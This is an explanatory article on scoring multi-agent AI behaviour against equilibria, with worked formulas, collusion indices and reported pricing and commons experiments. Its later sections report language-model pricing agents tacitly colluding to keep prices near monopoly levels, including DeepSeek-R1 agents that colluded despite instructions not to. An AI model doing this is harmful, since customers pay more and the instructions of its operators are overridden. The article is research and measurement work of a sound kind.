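# Scoring groups of AI agents against game-theoretic equilibria

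## What does it mean to score a group of AI agents against an equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry (2006) defines the field in a way that allows for outcomes none of the players intended, which is a large part of why people who test AI systems borrow from game theory. An AI agent (software that pursues a goal with some independence, now often built around a large language model) may set prices for a shop, bid in an auction or draw on a shared resource. Each agent can do its own job competently while the group depletes the resource or overcharges customers.

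To find out whether that happens, researchers have several agents play in a simulated market or fishery and compare the result with an outcome derived from theory, called the reference outcome or benchmark. A score measures where the observed outcome lies relative to this benchmark, which is very often an equilibrium.

Raw results don't show whether a group of agents behaved safely or dangerously. Suppose that four fishing agents land 310 tonnes in a simulated year, and that two pricing agents earn 4,000 euros a week. The two figures can't be averaged because their units differ, and neither has a natural zero. The 4,000 euros might be the little that fierce competition leaves, or nearly everything a monopolist could take. Researchers who train negotiating agents face the same problem. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), each of six environments maps its outcomes to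 a range from 0 to 1, and the reward is meant to reflect how good an agreement is given what that scenario and role made possible.

Putting results on a common scale is not enough either, because someone still has to choose what 0 means. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports social welfare in several games as a percentage. Before any optimisation, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, had a team success rate of zero in both the shared-resource game and a public-goods game, yet it scored 66.6% and 72.7% on welfare, respectively. A reader who saw only the welfare scores would think these groups were doing fairly well.

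### Games, payoffs and reference outcomes

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much the player values that result, in units such as euros, fish or points. A strategy is a player's full plan, including how it will respond to whatever it observes during the game.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

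| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way. The same is true of B, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Its payoffs total 2, compared with 3 when only one agent defects and 4 when both cooperate, so the equilibrium yields half the best total.

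The "best total" is one version of the social optimum, the outcome that maximises a stated measure of welfare over everyone counted. Welfare here combines how far each player achieves its objectives, and there are several ways to calculate it. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on two-player games, considers three: the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worse-off player, and the product of the two players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs. All three gave the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios. The disagreements all came from Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each would rather the other swerved.

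The figure of one half depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table leaves the incentives and the equilibrium unchanged, but the equilibrium's total is now 22 against a best of 24, or 92%. Unlike a plain ratio, a score that fixes both ends of its scale at outcomes of the game does not change when a constant is added to every payoff.

Markets add two more reference outcomes. Imagine two stalls selling identical jars of honey. Each jar costs a stall 2 euros, and at a price of *p* euros customers buy 12 − *p* jars in total. The competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which supply equals demand when every trader takes the price as given. Here that is 2 euros and 10 jars, and the stalls make no profit. The joint-profit maximum, or monopoly outcome, is what a single owner of both stalls would choose. Here that is 7 euros and 5 jars, for a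 profit of 25 euros.

If the stalls set their own prices, the one-round Nash equilibrium is also 2 euros (to within a cent), because at any higher price either stall can take all the customers by charging slightly less. This match depends on the jars being identical. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the Nash price lies above cost when customers can tell the products apart, and they call the Nash price "the competitive outcome" in both cases. Pricing studies often use the term this way, which can mislead readers because "competitive" need not mean the textbook price-taking equilibrium.

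*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses the Nash equilibrium to diagnose whether behaviour fits the incentives in the game, and leaves open whether that behaviour is desirable. Models can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as Cobben and colleagues' tests of fifteen models released in late 2025 or earlier show. In prisoner's dilemmas framed as realistic scenarios, such as a negotiation over autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the social optimum 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. A score that counted equilibrium play would very likely reverse that ranking. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, models on average chose the Nash equilibrium in about 91% of games.

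### One round and many rounds

So far the players have met once. Sellers meet every day, and repetition changes what counts as an equilibrium.

The game in the table can also be repeated, with a chance *δ* of another round after each one. Suppose both players plan to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect in every later round. A player who sticks to the plan expects a total of 2/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Sticking to the plan is at least as good whenever *δ* is one half or more, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium too. At *δ* = 0.9, for example, a player expects 20 from sticking to the plan and 12 from defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists repeated play as one of the standard ways out of the dilemma, provided that the players have suitable expectations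 of each other, such as a norm of reciprocity.

Pricing software can arrive at something similar. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms compete on price repeatedly. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. A price cut triggered a period of punishment, then a gradual return to high prices.

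This makes it harder to choose a benchmark, because defecting in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game but no longer the only one. Players who care enough about later profits can sustain prices near the one-round equilibrium or near the monopoly level. Bichler and colleagues describe the theory of repeated games as one of existence, meaning that it establishes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a given set of agents will reach.

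Evaluators therefore usually use the static Nash outcome, the equilibrium of a single round, as the reference even when the agents play thousands of rounds. In the standard pricing models, a researcher can calculate it as a definite number before the experiment starts. It is also what sellers would do if nobody's price today could affect anybody's price tomorrow, so the gap above it gives a rough idea of what the agents gain by reacting to one another.

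There is some evidence that agents do settle near the equilibrium used as a reference. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market for identical goods where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled in the competitive region. But language-model agents could keep prices well above that region when they posted a new price every period and saw an unsummarised record of recent periods and rivals' prices.

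A drawback of this choice is that a group can score far above the static Nash outcome while playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents made a mistake or departed from self-interest, nor does it prove that anyone meant to collude.

### The failures behind a bad score

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a group of agents can fail by the agents' objectives and by whether outsiders want them to cooperate. The report was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area.

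Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. The report includes a small experiment with two driving models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. When agents have identical goals, there is an obvious optimum, so it is fairly simple to score the group by how far it falls short.

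Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any case where agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could be made better for at least one of them without making any of the others worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is one example.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want, typically because the agents gain at someone else's expense. The relevant baseline here is how the agents would do under competition, and the worry is that they do better than that.

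Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may harm everyone else more. They also exclude failures caused by incompetence. An outcome score cannot always exclude these, because a lake emptied by greedy agents gets the same score as one emptied by agents that are bad at arithmetic.

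Four kinds of game supply most of the tests, and each has a familiar counterpart.

Petrol stations across the road from each other play a pricing game. German stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins up by 28% in markets with two stations. They read this as strong evidence of collusion. A 28% rise is worrying, but it is not yet a score, because it doesn't measure how much of the gap to the monopoly price the stations have closed.

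People bidding online for a second-hand bicycle are playing an auction game. Each bidder knows what the bicycle is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the others. The seller hopes they won't agree on their bids beforehand.

Neighbours who pay into a fund for street lighting play a public-goods game. Suppose there are ten households, and each euro in the fund is worth 30 cents to every household. A euro then produces 3 euros of benefit for the street but only 30 cents for the household that pays it, so if the game is played once, nobody pays in equilibrium.

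People who fish a shared lake are playing a commons game. Each keeps their own catch, but all of them lose when the fish stop breeding. In GovSim, a 2024 test with a lake, a pasture and a pollution problem, the best of fifteen language models sustained the shared resource only 54% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the set-up still illustrates the problem well.

### When cooperation is bad news

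The earlier payoff table could describe two fishing boats or two petrol stations. For the boats, cooperating means a modest catch, defecting means taking all they can, and the lake survives only in the cell with payoffs of 2 and 2, where both cooperate. For the petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high, defecting means undercutting, and the same cell is a cartel. The equilibrium and the best total for the players are the same in both cases, so a score that puts 0 at mutual defection and 1 at mutual cooperation would give both cooperating pairs a 1. It would do so even though the boats' cooperation preserves the lake, while the petrol stations' cooperation gives drivers about the worst result available.

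The whole difference comes from leaving the motorists out of the table. The honey stalls show how including customers changes the result. At the competitive price, the stalls earn nothing and the customers get 50 euros of benefit beyond what they pay. At the monopoly price, the stalls earn 25 euros and the customers' benefit falls to 12.50. Monopoly is therefore the social optimum if only the stalls count, but competition is better when customers count too, with a total of 50 euros against 37.50.

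As a rule of thumb, cooperation is good in commons and public-goods games and bad in markets and auctions, but there are exceptions. Fishing boats that limit their catch far below what the lake can bear, in order to raise the price of fish, are acting as a cartel. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives other examples of harmful cooperation, such as criminals who use darkweb reputation systems and buyers or sellers who rig an auction together. Its general hypothesis is still that broad gains in the ability to cooperate should do more good than harm, because the benefit to those who cooperate is direct and the harm to those left out is a side effect. This may be right for society at large, but in a market with two sellers and a thousand customers, cooperation between the sellers harms the customers more than it benefits the sellers.

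An evaluator has to decide whose welfare to count before calculating anything, and the payoffs don't determine that choice. Cobben and colleagues add up only the two players' payoffs. That is reasonable for two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, since everyone else presumably wants restraint too. For two petrol stations, the same method would make a cartel the social optimum because the sum leaves out their customers.

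## Which formulas turn an outcome into a score?

After deciding whose welfare to count and which reference outcomes to use, an evaluator still has to choose a formula. The same result in a two-firm market can score 0.50, 0.75, 0.83 or 0.97, depending on the formula.

### Two firms and one demand curve

Two firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to make. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is then P = 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output. This is a Cournot market. The honey stalls were a Bertrand market because they set prices instead of quantities.

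If one firm makes q₁ units and its rival makes q₂, the first firm's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). This is largest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, and the rival's profit is largest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 4 units, so the total Nash output is 8. A single owner of both firms would choose total output Q to maximise Q(12 − Q), which gives 6. Sellers who took the price as given would expand until the price fell to their cost of zero, at a total output of 12.

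The customers' surplus, their benefit beyond what they pay, is Q²/2. Suppose two AI agents run the firms and settle on a combined output of 7.

| Outcome | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Customers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Nash | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Observed | 7 | 5 | 35 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| Monopoly | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

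### Interpolating between two reference outcomes

The interpolation index is

(x − N) / (C − N)

where x is the observed value, N is the value at the reference outcome that scores 0, and C is the value at the one that scores 1. N usually comes from the Nash equilibrium and C from the cooperative outcome. The denominator is the reference gap, and the index becomes unreliable when that gap is small or negative.

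On profit, the two firms score (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses this version with average profit per firm and writes it as Δ, following Calvano and colleagues. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) also sets competition at 0 and collusion at 1, but calculates both benchmarks from expected profit over a whole episode of many periods. This suits sellers with limited stock, who have to consider future sales when they set today's price.

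The index can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the two firms produced the competitive output of 12, they would score (0 − 32)/4 = −8.

Multiplying every payoff by the same constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the index. Switching from euros to cents makes both the numerator and the denominator a hundred times larger. If each firm also owes 10 euros in rent whatever it produces, the three profit totals fall by 20, to 15, 12 and 16, and the score is still 3/4. In general, replacing every value v with av + b, where a is positive, turns the index into a(x − N)/[a(C − N)], and a cancels.

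The formula is much older than AI pricing agents. Vernon Smith, an economist who pioneered laboratory markets, used it in 1981 to measure how far a monopolist could exploit its position under different trading rules. EconPort's *Experiments on Monopoly Behavior under the Double Auction Institution* gives his "index of monopoly effectiveness" as

M = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

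The Experimental Economics Center's *Monopoly Restraint Experiment Parameters* (2006) describes an experiment in which one seller could sell up to ten units and each of five buyers could buy up to two. In some sessions they traded by double auction, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices and either side can accept, and M was about 0.6 in the final periods. In other sessions the seller posted a price that buyers could only take or leave, and M was 1.

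EconPort, drawing on later reviews, gives the usual explanation that buyers in a double auction can hold out for a lower price and still buy later in the same period. Under posted offers, a buyer who walks away loses the purchase. Later studies have mostly agreed that double auctions restrain monopolists. *Controlling Monopoly Power in a Double-Auction Market Experiment* (Attanasi, Boun-My and colleagues, 2020) found the same with 1,008 students, but it also lists several studies in which the monopolist kept its advantage.

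Smith gave the competitive outcome a score of 0, which is natural when there is only one seller. With two sellers, the choice of zero makes a large difference. Two firms that together earn 35 out of a possible 36 score 35/36, or 0.97, if zero is set at the competitive profit of 0, but only 3/4, or 0.75, if it is set at the Nash profit of 32.

### Measuring distance in choices

The same formula can score what the agents chose instead of what they earned. An output of 7 is halfway from the Nash output of 8 to the monopoly output of 6, so it scores (7 − 8)/(6 − 8) = 0.50. Scoring by price also gives 0.50, because equal changes in output produce equal changes in price when the demand curve is a straight line. If demand is not linear, price and output can give different scores.

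Profit gives a higher score than price or quantity because the profit curve flattens near its peak. Cutting output from 8 to 7 raises the firms' profit by 3, while cutting it from 7 to 6 raises it by only 1.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calculates its collusion index from average price and also writes it Δ. Its monopoly price is about 1.925, the same as in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, but the two indices are different measures. The two-firm market would score 0.50 on one and 0.75 on the other.

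The price and profit versions of the score can differ in sign. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, calculated both for four earlier sets of laboratory experiments with human players. In one of these, five groups of four players set quantities and knew little about their rivals. They scored 0.14 on price, which looks mildly collusive, and −0.38 on profit, which looks more competitive than Nash. Groups that set prices in the same study scored −0.10 on price and −0.24 on profit. The quantity-setters look more collusive than the price-setters on price but less collusive on profit, although with so few groups neither difference was statistically significant.

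Averaging can produce this kind of conflict. Suppose the two firms each make 5 units in one round and 9 in the next. Their average output is 7, so they score 0.50 on quantity. Their profits are 35 and 27, an average of 31, so they score −0.25 on profit. Swings in output reduce the firms' profits, but their average output doesn't reflect this loss.

Multiplying all payoffs by a constant, or adding one, doesn't affect a score built from choices, because the agents' choices and the reference choices stay the same. A price index is also unaffected when all prices shift by the same amount. In *A laboratory stress-test of bid, double and offer auctions*, Søberg (2002) added the same amount to buyers' values and the seller's costs, and changed that amount from period to period. The competitive price ranged from 24 to 69 experimental dollars, but the monopoly price was always 8 higher. A price 4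 above the competitive level would therefore score 0.50 in every period. The ratio of the monopoly price to the competitive price would fall from 1.33 at the lowest competitive price to 1.12 at the highest, even though the seller's market power had not changed.

### Ratios to the optimum

The efficiency ratio divides achieved welfare by welfare at the social optimum. In the two-firm market, customers and firms together achieve welfare of 59.5 out of a possible 72, so the ratio is 0.83.

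The price of anarchy is the optimal total surplus divided by the surplus at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. The two-firm game has an optimal surplus of 72 and a single equilibrium with a surplus of 64, so both ratios are 72/64 = 1.125. Some papers invert the fraction, which would give 0.89 here, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. Both ratios measure how much surplus self-interested play loses in a particular game. They don't use observed behaviour, so an evaluator still needs the efficiency ratio to measure how a particular group of agents played.

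Changing the units doesn't affect these ratios, but adding or subtracting a constant does, as the prisoner's dilemma showed when every payoff rose by 10. For example, if the evaluator subtracts the two firms' rent from welfare, the efficiency ratio drops from 59.5/72, or 0.83, to 39.5/52, or 0.76.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in traffic. If drivers choosing between two routes take 20 minutes on average in equilibrium and 15 at the optimum, the price of anarchy is 20/15, or 1.33. Including the hour they all spend on the motorway beforehand lowers the ratio to 80/75, or 1.07. The equilibrium then looks almost efficient, although every driver takes the same route as before.

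To fix this, they propose measuring savings from a meaningful reference point, such as the journey time at which a driver would stay at home. Suppose that time is 30 minutes without the motorway and 90 minutes with it. In both cases, drivers save 10 minutes in equilibrium and 15 at the optimum, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium savings is 1.5. This change turns the efficiency ratio into an interpolation index on which staying at home scores 0. The two firms' 0.83 is already on such an index, where no trade scores 0, provided that the evaluator treats the rent the same way at both ends of the scale.

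A harder problem arises when the players' payoffs have no common unit. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. A prisoner's dilemma can produce these numbers. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. The best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 4. Tripling the first player's payoffs raises the equilibrium total to 8 and the best total to 13, and the social optimum changes from mutual cooperation to the first player defecting while the second cooperates.

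Interpolation indices have the same weakness when they use total payoffs. Adding a separate constant to each player's payoffs leaves the index unchanged, but multiplying each player's payoffs by a separate factor can change it. An index built from choices is also affected if its upper end is the choice that maximises the total payoff, because the multipliers can change which choice that is.

Measuring welfare as a product keeps the score from changing when one player's gains are rescaled. Shilov and colleagues multiply the players' gains over a baseline instead of adding them, so tripling one player's gains triples both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio stays at 9/4. One of the welfare measures in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark was also a product of this kind. Adding gains is fine for firms that earn euros, but for two language models playing for points in a made-up story,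 it assumes that a point is worth the same to both. An evaluator who reports a total should state that assumption.

In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, Zai and Berry (2026) define the price of collusion as welfare at the Nash equilibrium divided by welfare at the collusive outcome. A value above 1 means collusion has reduced welfare. In their two-firm market, full collusion gives 64/54, or about 1.19.

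Zai and Berry simulated wireless companies that share a band of radio spectrum and learn their prices by trial and error. When no established company held a band of its own, the learned prices gave a ratio of about 0.886, meaning that tacit collusion slightly raised welfare. This happened because the Nash price in that version of the market is zero, which draws so many customers onto the band that they slow each other down. A modest price eases the congestion by reducing the number of customers.

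Agents can still harm their customers when the price of collusion is below 1. In this model, the sum of the price and the cost of congestion rises whenever all the companies raise their prices, so customers lose and the companies gain more than the total gain.

The efficiency ratio also doesn't measure how the gains from trade are divided. In Søberg's market, a monopolist that charges everybody one price achieves 92% efficiency while taking 75% of the gains. A monopolist that could charge each buyer the most they would pay for each unit would achieve 100% efficiency and take all the gains. The ratio doesn't reliably rise with competition either. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) contains an example with ten suppliers in which the monopoly output achieves 3/4 of the possible welfare, and the Cournot equilibrium achieves only 56/81, or about 0.69.

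Some benchmarks divide by a Nash value instead of an optimum. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests the social behaviour of language-model agents, includes both kinds of ratio among its indicators. Dividing by a Nash value is risky because the value can easily be zero. In matching pennies, where one player wins a coin if the two choices match and loses one if they differ, each player's expected payoff in equilibrium is zero.

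### From the worst total to the best

A further option is to put 0 at the worst possible total, W, and 1 at the best, O:

(x − W) / (O − W)

If the price can't fall below zero, the worst total profit in the two-firm market is 0, the same as in the competitive outcome, so the profit score on this scale is 0.97. The worst total surplus is also 0, when neither firm produces anything, so the surplus score is 0.83.

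In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the worst total (W) a score of −1, the Nash equilibrium total (N) 0 and the best total (O) +1. A total x scores (x − N)/(O − N) if it is at or above N and (x − N)/(N − W) if it is below. If a game has several equilibria, N comes from the lowest-welfare symmetric one. They had copies of the same model play each other once, without communication, and told each copy that its counterpart was running the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models scored below −0.5, more than halfway from Nash to the worst total, in games where both players gain by choosing different actions.

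Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change either score. But the two-sided score scales gains and losses relative to Nash by different amounts. Suppose a game's worst, Nash and best totals are 0, 8 and 10. A total of 9 scores +0.5, and a total of 4 scores −0.5. A model that gets 9 in one trial and 4 in the next has an average score of 0, the same as Nash play, though its average total is 6.5 rather than 8. Sinishaw and colleagues report averages over trials, so an average score near 0 on their scale doesn't necessarily indicate average payoffs near Nash.

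A scale that starts from the worst total also depends on an outcome that may never occur. Suppose someone adds a ruinous action to that game that no agent ever picks, and the worst possible total becomes −10. Nash play then scores 0.9 instead of 0.8 on the one-sided scale, and the total of 4 rises from −0.5 to −0.22 on the two-sided scale. Designers can therefore make models look better just by giving the agents a worse option to avoid.

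### Choosing among the four numbers

An evaluator who suspects the two firms of colluding should report 0.75. Coordination could raise the firms' profit above the one-round Nash equilibrium level, and the agents captured 75% of that possible gain. Because the score counts only profit above the Nash level, it excludes what the firms earn just because there are only two of them.

The 0.97 does count that profit. It measures how much of a monopolist's advantage over price-taking sellers the firms have, whatever the reason. They would score 32/36, or 0.89, at the Nash output, so presenting 0.97 as evidence of collusion would be badly misleading. It is the right number for evaluating a market's structure or trading rules, as in Smith's experiments.

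The 0.50 means that the agents have moved their output halfway from Nash towards monopoly, but it does not measure how much anybody gained or lost. This score suits a study of how agents set prices or quantities, especially one that follows a change in behaviour over time. Near the monopoly point, it is a better guide to behaviour than profit. If the firms cut output again, from 7 to 6.5, the quantity score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, whereas their profit rises only from 35 to 35.75.

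The share of the possible gains from trade that the market delivered, here 0.83, measures the effect on everyone taken together. It should be reported beside the scores for Nash play (0.89) and outright monopoly (0.75), because without them 0.83 could look like a good result. The share also doesn't show how the gains were split between firms and customers. Compared with the Nash outcome, the firms are 3 better off and their customers 7.5 worse off, and an evaluator who cares mainly about the customers should report that loss directly.

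## How are pricing agents scored between competition and monopoly?

Most researchers who score pricing agents use the small simulated market that Calvano and colleagues set up for their 2020 experiments with learning algorithms. Later studies have kept its demand formula and costs but changed the number of sellers or the kind of agent. The market's Nash and monopoly prices set the two ends of the collusion index, Δ.

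### The standard test market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Every customer buys one of the products or nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers. If it were smaller, a slight price cut would win over more customers.

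If both firms charge 1.50, each sells to 47% of customers. If one cuts its price to 1.40, its share rises to 57%, but its profit per potential customer falls from 0.234 to 0.227 because it earns less on each sale. Unlike the honey stalls, these firms have no reason to undercut each other all the way down to cost.

At the Nash price, neither firm gains from a small change. A firm that raises its price slightly earns the increase on each of its sales, s. It also loses customers at a rate of s(1 − s)/0.25, and each lost customer costs it the margin, p − 1. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

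p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

The share s depends on p, so there is no simple formula for p, but repeated substitution soon finds it. If both firms charge 1.50, s is 0.468 and the right-hand side of the equation is 1.470. Substituting 1.470 for p gives 1.473, and further rounds still give 1.473 to three decimal places.

A single owner of both firms loses less by raising prices, because a customer who leaves one product may buy the other. If the owner raises both prices together, sales drop only because more people buy nothing. The condition becomes

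p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s)

and the solution is 1.925. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* includes both derivations.

Each firm's profit per potential customer is 0.2229 at the Nash price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. Suppose that two agents settle on 1.70 each, which earns them 0.3042. Their score is

Δ = (0.3042 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.71

even though 1.70 is only halfway between the two reference prices.

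If the firms set prices only once, each would gain by undercutting the monopoly price. When both charge that price, 1.925, a firm that cuts to 1.66 raises its own profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and lowers its rival's to 0.200. A firm that doesn't cut its price must either expect to lose by it later or have failed to notice the opportunity. Researchers disagree about which explains the high scores.

### What the learning algorithms scored

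Calvano and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and could see both firms' prices from the previous round. There were therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of situation and price.

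The program keeps a table with an estimate, for each combination, of the total profit that will follow. Profit one round later counts for 95% as much. After each round, the program updates the entry for the combination it has just tried:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best entry for the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which the researchers varied from 0.025 to 0.25. The program starts by picking prices at random, then gradually explores less and picks the price with the highest entry more often.

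Two such programs played each other until neither one's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions planned for each, the average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was 0.85 at the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about what two firms would score by each charging 1.77. Scores fell as the number of firms rose, but prices stayed well above the Nash level with three or four firms.

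The agents choose from 15 prices, and the exact Nash price isn't one of them. The two nearest prices score about −0.02 and 0.12, so a score of 0.12 may reflect only rounding.

Agents that had learned nothing would score above 0, because most of the available prices lie above Nash. A calculation from the demand formula shows that two sellers who always picked at random from the 15 prices would score about 0.50. The programs' score of 0.85 is about 0.35 above random pricing, compared with 0.85 above Nash. An evaluator who limits agents to a list of prices should report the random score too.

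### Language models in the same market

The Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, which few shops could run with real customers. Language models don't need this training, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses them instead.

Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The prompt included the agent's production cost but not the demand formula or the fact that its rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers also varied the currency scale and corrected for it afterwards, because a language model might treat a price of 1.80 differently from a price of 18.

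Fish and colleagues asked every agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation in any prompt. They compared two endings to the opening instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they reminded the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive options, and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

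Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the Nash level with both endings. With the profit reminder, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two firms' total profit came close to the monopoly total. When asked, the agents with the profit reminder consistently answered that undercutting a rival sells more.

The size of this effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profit reminder, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the ending about undercutting, 29% of runs ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. In the runs without currency scaling, seven for each ending, the paper's price-based index was 0.57 with the profit reminder, more than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly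 price, and −0.17 with the ending about undercutting, slightly below Nash. Because a few lines of text changed the same model's score this much, a score applies to the combination of model and prompt.

GPT-4 is now a very old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the findings still hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Telling agents not to collude may not prevent it. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended to collude tacitly when their prompts told them not to.

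### Four sellers and four models

Rival shops may well buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case by putting four sellers in the market and varying which language model ran each one.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, and turned reasoning down as far as the settings allowed. There were 11 line-ups: four with a single model, six with two models running two sellers each, and one with all four models. Each line-up had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and Lee scored the last 50 rounds of each run. The prompt was a shortened version of the one with the profit reminder, and the agents saw the previous 20 rounds and their own brief notes.

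Adding two sellers lowers the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.33 because each seller has more rivals to lose customers to. It raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05 because a single owner now has four products, and a customer who leaves one is more likely to buy another than to buy nothing. Profit per seller is then 0.0815 at the Nash price and 0.2011 at the monopoly price. In the table, a run counts as settled if at most five of the last 50 rounds included a price change of more than 0.005 by any seller.

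| Sellers | Mean Δ | Average price | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
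| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers took 79% of the monopoly rent, which here means the extra profit a monopoly would earn over the Nash equilibrium. Gemini sellers took 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none.

The GPT sellers' average price was well above the monopoly price. On its own, the −0.15 would look like fierce competition, because profit falls when prices are too high as well as when they are too low. Prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 GPT runs and fell below cost in two, while the other four runs ended near the monopoly profit. On average, customers were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly. Lee therefore reports a price index next to Δ and counts how many runs ended in each condition.

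Some Gemini markets had the same problem. Every Gemini seller in the study opened at 3.00, and in some runs the price never came down. At 3.00 each seller earns 0.034, less than half the Nash profit, which gives a Δ of about −0.40. Lee counts four of these runs, but also reports that sellers earned substantially more than the Nash profit in 18 of the 20 Gemini runs, so the true number is probably lower.

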